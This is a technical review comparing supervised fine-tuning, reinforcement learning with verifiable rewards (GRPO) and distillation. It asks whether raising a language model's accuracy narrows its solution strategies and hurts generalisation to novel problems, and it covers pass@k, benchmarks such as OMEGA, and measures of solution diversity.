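# Does post-training that raises average accuracy reduce out-of-distribution generalisation? Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation compared

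## The question and the training methods it compares

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts. Post-training is all the training developers then apply to a base model to make it useful, or accurate on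 chosen tasks.

After post-training, a model answers correctly more often on problems like those it trained on. But many problems can be solved in more than one way, and a model can gain accuracy by using its best approach nearly every time. The question is whether the model then loses its other approaches, and so can no longer solve problems in new settings where its usual approach fails.

The answer may depend on whether a model is trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) or distillation. Developers usually use these methods in sequence. In a recipe that Lambert traces to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model, developers start with a general round of SFT, use further SFT and extensive RL to produce a set of specialist models, and then use distillation to merge the specialists into one model. To learn what each method does, researchers have to separate their effects.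 Most of their controlled experiments use open models of about 1 to 35 billion parameters.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a problem. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a training method that adjusts token probabilities also shifts probability from some whole solutions to others.

In SFT, developers supply example answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token. For a problem x and an example answer y, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

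L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model assigns to the answer's t-th token, given the problem and the earlier answer tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens the model was least likely to write add the most. Lambert notes that this is the pre-training loss with the problem's tokens left out of the sum.

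The SFT loss does not measure correctness. It is lowest when the model's answers have the same frequencies as the examples. If 70% of the examples solve an equation by factoring and 30% by the quadratic formula, a model that minimises the loss will factor 70% of the time and use the formula 30% of the time. Methods that don't appear in the examples lose probability, because the probabilities must sum to one.

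Another weakness of SFT is that the model trains only on continuing text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

### Reinforcement learning with an automatic check

In RL, the model trains on its own attempts, called rollouts. It writes several for each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the rewarded rollouts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. The checking program replaces the reward model, a second network that earlier forms of RL use to score answers.

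Many versions add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = the average, over text drawn from P, of log(P/Q)

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

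Much of the research on RL for reasoning uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. If the i-th rollout in a group earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. A further rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to push a token's probability very far in a single update. The original version drew 64 rollouts per question, set β to 0.04 and took its scores from a reward model; later work commonly puts the automatic check in that place.

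If four rollouts in a group of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so a rare success counts for much more. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal (Cui, Li and Li, 2026, *A Brief Overview*).

GRPO gives equal advantages to all correct rollouts in the same group, however they reached the answer, so the reward does not favour one kind of correct solution over another. But a kind of solution that never appears in a group cannot be reinforced there, and GRPO has no demonstrations that could reintroduce it.

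### Distillation in three forms

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. In its simplest form, the teacher generates solutions and the student is trained on them with SFT. The loss is the same as the one given above, and only the source of the examples differs.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate the limits of training on a teacher's solutions with a student that makes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution never contains that error, so it doesn't show how to continue from it. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on text it writes itself. At each position in the student's rollout, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training reduces KL(student‖teacher), summed over the positions. In a common implementation, the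 signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A token with probability 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student gets +0.69, and one with those probabilities reversed gets −0.69. The student thus gets a signal for every token, whereas GRPO gives one number for the whole attempt.

The KL divergence between two models depends on their order. Suppose a teacher divides its solutions equally between strategies A and B, and a student uses only A. KL(student‖teacher) is then log 2, only about 0.69, but KL(teacher‖student) is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to solutions that the teacher writes half the time. A student that can copy its teacher perfectly brings both divergences to zero. A student that can't is penalised much less for dropping a strategy under on-policy distillation, which uses the first divergence, than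 under SFT on the teacher's texts, which uses the second. Lambert shows that RL with a KL penalty also minimises a divergence that puts the trained model first, with an ideal reward-seeking model as the target, while SFT minimises one that puts the data first.

In self-distillation, the same model acts as both student and teacher, but as teacher it sees extra information, such as a correct solution. Song and Zheng call this information privileged because the model will not normally have it once deployed. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) describe a widely used version in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. The student writes a group of rollouts, and a checker picks out the correct ones. For each rollout in the group, one of the correct rollouts is chosen at random and added to the teacher's prompt. The teacher, whose parameters are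 a slowly moving average of the student's, then computes next-token probabilities along the student's rollout, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

All of these methods adjust the probabilities of tokens in some text. They differ in where the text comes from and in how much weight each token has in the update.

| Method | Author of the training text | Weight on each token |
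|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model, in advance | 1 |
| GRPO | The model itself | The rollout's advantage, equal for all its tokens |
| Distillation on a teacher's texts | The teacher, in advance | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Log of teacher's probability over student's |
| Self-distillation | The student | The same, with the better-informed model as teacher |

### Novel problems, strategies and repeated attempts

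In-distribution test problems come from the same source as the training problems. Out-of-distribution (OOD) problems differ from the training problems in some stated way, but the size of that difference varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* treats two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MATH, as in-domain and every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including other mathematics tests. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics and tested on twelve tasks outside it, including science questions and action planning.

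A strategy is a high-level way of solving a problem, however the solution is worded. Two algebraic proofs that differ only in their variable names use the same strategy, while a geometric proof of the same fact uses a different one.

The usual score for a model is pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. At large k it measures coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once. Pass@1 and coverage can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

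Generating exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeds gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts per problem (200 in their paper), count the c correct ones, and average the following quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that a random selection of k contains no success. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k as conditions for using the estimator.

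Sampling settings also affect the result. Temperature controls how evenly the model samples from the possible tokens. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing two training methods at a single temperature can therefore favour one of them.

### Two models and two strategies

Suppose that every problem in a training set can be solved with either of two strategies, A and B. After post-training, model 1 solves a problem with A on 90% of its attempts and never uses B. Model 2 succeeds with A on 48% of its attempts and with B on 32%, for a total of 80%. Model 1 has the higher average accuracy. Both models are then given new problems that can be solved with B but not with A.

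| | Familiar problems, 1 attempt | Familiar problems, 8 attempts | A fails, 1 attempt | A fails, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | over 99.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 80% | over 99.99% | 32% | 95% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.68⁸ because model 2 fails on 68% of its attempts and would have to fail on all eight to miss a problem. Model 1 stays at zero however many attempts it gets. Results on familiar problems don't reveal this weakness. Model 1 has the higher pass@1 there, and pass@8 does not distinguish the models because A alone can solve every familiar problem. The difference shows up only in a count of strategies or a test on which A fails.

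The example simplifies in several ways. It treats attempts as independent and assumes that model 2 keeps choosing A as often as before, although a capable model might switch after A fails. It also sets model 1's probability of B to exactly zero. If B still succeeded once in a thousand attempts, model 1 would solve a new problem less than 1% of the time with eight attempts but 63% of the time with a thousand, so B could be recovered with enough sampling. Finally, the example uses new problems on which A fails. If they were longer versions of the old problems and A still worked, model 1 might well have kept its lead. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a real version of the example using path-finding in graphs, where self-distilled models failed once some of the routes were removed.

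### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether post-training "generalises" often run together three questions that need different measurements.

Retention is whether a model keeps its old abilities, such as whether it still translates as well after training on mathematics as it did before. Researchers measure retention by testing the model on earlier tasks before and after training, and they call a loss forgetting. Transfer is whether the model gains new abilities beyond the trained task, such as whether training on mathematics also improves its answers in physics. Measuring transfer requires comparing the trained model with the base model on tasks absent from the training set. The survival of alternatives is whether the model can still solve the same mathematics problems in more than one way.

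A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Model 1 might translate perfectly and carry strategy A over to physics, yet have lost strategy B entirely. Losing B could count as a kind of forgetting, but an ordinary retention test would not detect it as long as A gave the right answers.

The answers are disputed partly because experiments differ in their base models, in how many solutions each method learns from and in what they count as new. The popular summary that SFT memorises while RL generalises is a claim about transfer, but people also apply it to the other two questions. Theory has not settled the matter either. RL tends to concentrate on solutions the model already favours, which Lambert gives as a reason why old abilities survive and Nicolicioiu and colleagues give as a reason why variety shrinks.

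## How tests of novel situations are built

Researchers build an out-of-distribution test by changing something about the problems a model trained on. If the trained strategy still works after the change, the test measures how reliably the model applies it. If the strategy no longer works, the test measures whether the model has another one. The same drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the model made more mistakes with a familiar method in one test and that it lacked an alternative method in another.

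### What changes between training and test

Some tests change the rules of the task. In the card game GeneralPoints, for example, a model combines four card values to make 24, and jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The model can still search through sums and products in the same way, but it must use the new values. *Tape* (2026) tests conventional RL agents, which are not language models, on rule changes in cellular automata, simple systems of cells that update by a fixed rule.

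Test problems may also be larger or harder. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a training problem on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon with a test problem about a 12-sided polygon. The counting method is the same but takes more steps, so there are more chances of error.

When a test changes the subject, it is harder to say what success requires. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of checks. Programming requires knowledge that mathematics problems don't supply, but checking steps and backtracking are useful in both. Such habits can transfer. After SFT on solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 53.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly,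 up from 44.1%. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that gains from RL transferred inconsistently and could vanish in subjects with different reasoning patterns. A failure in a new subject may come from missing knowledge as easily as from a lost strategy, so these tests alone are weak evidence about alternative strategies.

Tests of combination put familiar parts into new arrangements. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) describes a model that has seen the commands "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" and must translate "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. The model only has to use parts it knows correctly, without a new strategy. Other combinations demand more, as in OMEGA, where a model trained on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials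 has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. One way is to factor both polynomials and pick out the shared factor, x² + 1. Neither kind of training problem teaches this method by itself.

Finally, researchers can make a different strategy necessary by removing an easy route, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues did in their graph task. In an experiment in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), a robot could complete its task at either of two targets, but the route to the left one was shorter and earned slightly more reward. When the left target was blocked, a controller trained only to maximise reward failed, while one trained to keep several routes went to the right one.

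### OMEGA

OMEGA has three kinds of test, named after the categories in cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's typology of creativity. Exploratory tests use harder versions of the training problems. Compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. Transformative tests use problems that resemble the training problems, but the familiar method fails on them or becomes impractically long. The training problems come from 40 generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles.

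In one transformative pair, the training problems are equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, which a model can solve by listing the possible rational roots and trying each one. The test equation, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, has no rational roots. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵.

Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 1,000 problems per experiment. They drew 64 rollouts per problem and applied no KL penalty. The two models showed the same pattern. The table gives some of the accuracy changes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points.

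| Test | Problems like those in training | Novel problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory: geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional: polygon rotation and pattern matching | nearly +70 and +16 | +15 |
| Transformative: matrix rank | +56 | −30 |

The exploratory gains shrank as problems became harder. On greatest common divisors, training on difficulty levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

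Most compositional tests showed little or no gain, and the polynomial divisor problems showed none. The 15-point gain in the table depended on which skills the model was trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained on linear equations and whole-number divisors instead, accuracy on the same combined problems fell from 5% to 2%. That training also lowered accuracy from 30% to 12% on a second set, which combined matrix rank with probability.

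On most transformative problems, accuracy was near zero after RL, but it had typically been below 20% before. These results therefore mainly show that RL did not create the missing strategy. They provide little evidence that RL destroyed an existing one, because the starting model already failed most of these problems. The exception is matrix rank, where accuracy fell from 70% to about 40%. Its training problems give a matrix of numbers, which a model can reduce row by row. One test problem describes an n × n checkerboard of ones and zeros, whose rank is 2 because it has only two different rows.

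The matrix-rank result is the closest OMEGA comes to measuring whether a model has lost an alternative strategy, but the evidence is limited. Each transformative set had only 20 to 50 problems, and the published settings list a single random seed. Row reduction also still works on a checkerboard of any given size, so the model may have had a usable strategy even when it answered wrongly. In another transformative setting, accuracy rose by 10 points, but the model's solutions still used its naive method, on variants easy enough for that method to work. Accuracy alone would have suggested a new strategy. OMEGA has no SFT or distillation runs, so its results cannot rank the training methods.

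### Later tests

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the three kinds of test to programming in a benchmark called DELTA. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The trained model solved 70–85% of problems at the training difficulty but under 10% of the hardest ones. On problems that combined skills, such as a container that both rotates and moves, accuracy rose from near zero to 60–70%, a much better result than in OMEGA. They attribute this to the structure of code, since a program can merge two modules without any new reasoning step. Accuracy stayed near zero on transformative problems, such as those with starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

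Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, included problems that the model's familiar strategy cannot solve. They pre-trained a small model on an invented grammar whose rules replace short strings with single symbols. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. The model must reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs valid shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a". Because the researchers wrote the grammar, a program can classify every step as a single rule, a valid shortcut or an invalid rewrite.

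Before post-training, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. With SFT on its own correct solutions to the same prompts, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the RL experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, where four groups of 40 problems were too long for the step-by-step method. After a round of SFT that demonstrated only single steps, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four groups within 16 attempts, and every success used at least one valid shortcut.

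The training differed from OMEGA's in a way that may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the grammar experiment, 40% of the RL training problems were already too long for the rule-by-rule method, so the reward favoured shortcuts. In OMEGA, the familiar method worked on the training problems, and the reward did not favour any other. Abdulsalam and colleagues thus show that RL can build a new strategy when training requires one, but they do not test whether a model keeps an existing alternative strategy when training does not require it.

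*Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems with two easily distinguished strategies: working forwards through a calculation to evaluate it, or backwards to invert it. Some models learned only one strategy during SFT. After RL on longer problems, their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones. A model that had learned both strategies before RL did better, because RL taught it to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems.

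### Faults that create or hide a loss

A test can show that post-training caused a loss only if it also covers the model before post-training. Tests of finished models usually lack this comparison. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that the familiar diagnosis became wrong. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, though more accurate than many other models on unaltered cases, had a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models with extended reasoning off and found that they responded more to how a problem looked than to what it required. The errors in both studies could date from pre-training. Some comparisons of training methods also leave out the earlier model. On a test of longer commands with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Fu and Liu report 11.9% for SFT and 18.5% for GRPO, but give no score for the model before either was applied, so their results can't show whether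 either method caused a loss.

The choice of checkpoint can reverse a result. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT on mathematics, its instruction-following accuracy fell from 64.2% after one pass through the data, but reached 68.9% after eight. An early checkpoint can therefore understate SFT. A late checkpoint can understate RL, because accuracy sometimes collapses late in training, as Huang, Xu and Li (2026) observed in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* under five RL recipes, on models from the Qwen and Phi families. Picking the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 can also bias the comparison. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), SFT checkpoints with higher pass@1 tended to reach a lower peak pass@10 after subsequent RL, with a correlation of −0.75.

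A grader may reject a correct answer because of its format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this in a model that reasons in Greek, where RL cut the rate of answer-format failures from 24.1% to 2.5%. A control run with random rewards, but the same data and number of steps, left the rate unchanged, so the improvement came from the reward. If a test counts only accepted answers, this improvement can look like better reasoning. OMEGA's training also rewarded correct formatting, which may account for part of its gains. A test can also underestimate a model's reasoning if the model keeps using its training format on a new task that requires a different one.

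Overlap between pre-training data and test problems can hide a loss of generalisation, because a model may recall an answer after losing the method for working it out. It could also create an apparent loss, if post-training disturbs recalled answers but leaves the model's methods intact. DELTA reduces this risk by using new puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, and a new programming syntax for the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid the problem in their grammar experiment by generating all the pre-training data themselves.

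Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to pass@k, because blind guessing among four options gives a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%. A model that varies its guesses also gains more from repeated attempts than one that always gives the same wrong answer, so varied guessing can be mistaken for varied strategies. This weakens the evidence from the science questions that Nicolicioiu and colleagues scored at pass@16. Their graph task avoids this problem because a model has to write out a complete path.

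Unequal training is hard to remove from a comparison of methods. Fu and Liu's GRPO models first went through SFT and then trained further, so part of their lead may come from the additional training. Even with equal compute, results can depend on how often the training examples are repeated. Ren and colleagues compared SFT schedules of 640 updates each on Qwen3-14B-Base. One pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8% on the graduate-level science questions, barely above the base model's 44.1%, while eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9%. A researcher who tested only the one-pass schedule would have concluded that SFT on mathematics hardly transfers to science.

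Average accuracy can hide complete failure on some problems. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a model deliberately built to contain 20 competing behaviours, each answering three of six question types. RL on three of the types raised accuracy on those to about 60%, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero, so the average over all six was about 30%. If the 20 behaviours were equally common before RL, the model would have answered each type half the time, and its average would also have been about 30%. Sun and colleagues describe a similar effect in large mixed benchmarks, where easy problems obscure results on the few that the starting model could never solve.

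### Specification of a fair test

All methods should start from the same checkpoint, and the results should include that checkpoint's scores. A base model is preferable because an instruction-tuned model has already been through post-training. The methods should train on the same problems and use the same total compute, including the compute used to generate rollouts. SFT also needs example solutions. Taking them from the starting model's own correct rollouts, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did, keeps the information equal across methods. A separate SFT run on a stronger model's solutions can show how much the extra information adds.

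Each problem should be solvable by at least two strategies that a program can identify in a finished solution. Before training, the model must succeed with both at a measurable rate, or the tests cannot detect a loss of either. During training, both strategies should work, but one should be easier, so that training tends to favour it. In the main test, the favoured strategy fails and the other remains as difficult as before. In a control test, the less favoured strategy fails instead. If accuracy falls equally on both tests, the cause may be that the problems look unfamiliar.

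The test should require free-form answers and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, at several values of k. This helps separate a strategy that has become rare from one that is lost for most practical purposes. Pass@256 is 92% if the less favoured strategy still succeeds on 1% of attempts at every problem, but about 0.3% if it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

The test also needs enough problems and training runs. With one attempt at each problem and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 10 percentage points for 50 problems and about 2 for 1,000. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, so each method needs several random seeds. The rule for choosing checkpoints also needs to be fixed in advance. Nicolicioiu and colleagues' graph task comes close to this design. It has countable routes, a test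 that removes some of them, several values of k and three seeds, but it compares self-distillation only with RL, not SFT.

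## How the variety of a model's solutions is measured

Counting a model's strategies requires deciding which solutions use the same one. This is easy for routes through a graph but slow and open to dispute for mathematical arguments, so most papers report quantities that are easier to measure. These include pass@k, the entropy of the model's token probabilities, the number of different final answers and how much the solutions differ in wording. Any of these can rise while the number of strategies falls.

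### Pass@k and the slope of its curve

Researchers often treat pass@k at large k as a check that training has not cost a model its alternatives. For a single problem, it cannot serve this purpose. If each independent attempt is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula depends only on p, the total probability of a correct solution. How the model divides p among strategies makes no difference.

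Suppose one model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, always with the same strategy. Another uses three strategies, including that one, and solves the problem with each on 10% of its attempts.

| | One strategy | Three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pass@8 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Pass@32 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Average number of successful strategies in 8 attempts | 0.94 | 1.71 |
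| Average number of successful strategies in 32 attempts | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| Pass@8 if the shared strategy stops working | 0% | 83.2% |

The slope of the pass@k curve shows how much accuracy rises with more attempts. For a single problem, the slope adds no information beyond p, the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, because p determines the whole curve. Averaged over a test set, the slope reflects how a model's successes are spread across problems rather than how varied its strategies are. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 99.6% and 50% respectively. A flat curve shows that a model's successes are concentrated on certain problems, and lost strategies are only one possible reason for this.

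Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found that pass@k rose while the number of strategies fell. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO on MATH problems. Pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of strategies among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, though its strategy count fell less, from 1.96 to 1.76. The strategy counts come from MATH problems with at least three known strategies, so the two measurements cover different problems.

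### Entropy and the number of distinct answers

Token-level entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At each position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. Researchers average it over all positions. It is cheap to compute because nobody has to read or check the solutions.

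Average token entropy is a poor measure of how much a model's strategies vary. *DLER* (2025) found that most tokens in a model's reasoning have low entropy and only a small fraction have high entropy. *ARES* (2025) reports that the high-entropy tokens are often punctuation or function words, while a word such as "however", which can mark a change of direction, may have very low entropy. An even choice between "so" and "thus" adds as much entropy as an even choice between two methods. If a model chooses evenly between two methods at one token in a 300-token solution, that choice adds only about 0.002 nats to the average.

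Entropy also does not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that this problem remains when researchers compute entropy over whole solutions instead of single tokens. Wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so high entropy may only mean that the model produces many different wrong solutions. In one of the settings that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, self-distillation gave higher token entropy than RL but lower pass@16.

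Counting distinct final answers has a similar weakness. When a problem has one correct answer, every successful strategy produces it, so any other answers counted are wrong. The count therefore tends to fall as accuracy rises, whether or not the model's strategies become less varied.

The count is more useful on tasks with many acceptable answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks. They ran each program on fixed inputs, classed those that failed to run properly as invalid, and treated two programs as equivalent if all their outputs matched. When invalid programs counted against diversity, models trained on human preferences, with RL or related methods, scored higher than base or SFT models because far more of their programs worked. Among valid programs only, their output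 was less varied. The first comparison measures how much useful variety a user gets from a fixed number of attempts, while the second is closer to measuring whether training narrowed the model's correct solutions. Neither detects two different algorithms that produce the same output.

### Wording and embeddings

Lexical measures compare the words in different solutions, for example by calculating the share of three-word sequences that are unique. Embedding measures use a neural network to turn each solution into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

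To test such measures, Lee, Kim and colleagues asked people to judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same strategy. The measures often did not match these judgements. One reason is that solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions, whatever their strategy. The other is that small changes in notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, make solutions with the same strategy look different. After such changes, same-strategy pairs scored as farther apart than different-strategy pairs.

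The researchers then tested five measures on solutions from three base models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The measures could usually distinguish sets with one strategy from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two strategies from three, or three from four. A large drop in lexical diversity may therefore indicate a collapse to one strategy, but it is poor evidence about whether a model has lost only some of its strategies.

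*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) groups solutions by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and compares these groups with ones built from the solutions' text. Of the text groups, 81.8% were dominated by one mathematical topic, compared with 36.9% of the activation groups. Two language models judged that 82% and 77% of the activation groups reflected a coherent approach. This suggests that activations carry information about strategy that text comparisons miss, although the evidence depends on those models' judgement.

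### GRPO and fine-tuning compared on several measures

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to the same training runs. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used 1,500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K that the model solved on some but not all of eight attempts. They trained one group of models with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and the other with a form of SFT in which the model writes eight solutions to each problem and trains on its shortest correct one. Each method was run with three random seeds, and the final test used 100 new GSM8K problems with 32 attempts at each.

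| | GRPO | Fine-tuning on own shortest correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| Pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Share of unique three-word sequences in correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |

In every seed, entropy and the number of distinct answers moved in opposite directions under GRPO and fine-tuning. Pass@32 did not distinguish the two methods, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.951 to 0.988 for GRPO and 0.955 to 0.990 for fine-tuning. Pass@1 distinguished them and was higher for GRPO. GRPO's correct solutions had 15% lower lexical diversity. The difference was still 14% after Rath and colleagues cut all solutions to the same maximum length, but it rests on two seeds because a logging error destroyed the data from the third.

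Most of the difference in distinct answers came from accuracy, because GRPO made fewer mistakes and so had fewer wrong answers that could differ from each other. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap shrank to 2–3%.

GSM8K leaves little room for differences at pass@32, since both methods are near 97%. Rath and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, where even pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO again led at one and two attempts, but from four attempts on the difference was too small to detect. GRPO led because it lost less accuracy than fine-tuning did, not because it improved on the starting checkpoint. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3 to 3.5 points at up to four attempts, while GRPO did not differ significantly from the starting checkpoint at any k.

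The experiment shows that pass@k can miss large changes in a model's output, but it does not show that GRPO removed strategies. Entropy also depends on wording, and the fall was more than 20 times what losing one even choice between two methods would cause in a 300-token solution. GSM8K problems may not offer many strategies to lose. Lee, Kim and colleagues searched its 1,319 test problems for ones with at least three workable strategies and found only nine, although their filter also excluded problems with short solutions. The experiment also used only one small model, and GRPO may not lower entropy in others. Rath and colleagues cite work in which it raised token entropy in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

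### UCC@k and counts of correct strategies

Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, proposed a measure that does depend on how a model divides its correct solutions. Unique Correct Count, or UCC@k, sorts the correct solutions to a problem into clusters and estimates how many clusters would appear in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts and sⱼ of them fall in the j-th correct cluster, then

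UCC@k = Σⱼ [1 − C(n−sⱼ, k) / C(n, k)]

Each term is the pass@k estimator applied to a single cluster. With one cluster per strategy, UCC@8 would be about 0.94 for the one-strategy model in the earlier example and 1.71 for the three-strategy model.

UCC@k can differ widely between models with almost the same pass@k. Lee, Lyou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several RL algorithms and tested the resulting models on MATH-500. The models trained with GRPO and a related algorithm, GPG, had almost the same pass@256 (90.0% and 90.4%), but their UCC@256 scores were 16.2 and 73.3.

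The meaning of these scores depends on how solutions are clustered. Lee, Lyou and colleagues group solutions by the words they share, giving more weight to rarer words. Their own algorithm, QUATRO, averaged 97 clusters per problem. Competition problems seldom have close to 97 strategies, so most of these clusters must be different wordings of the same strategies. UCC@k also tends to rise with accuracy, because more correct solutions can form more clusters.

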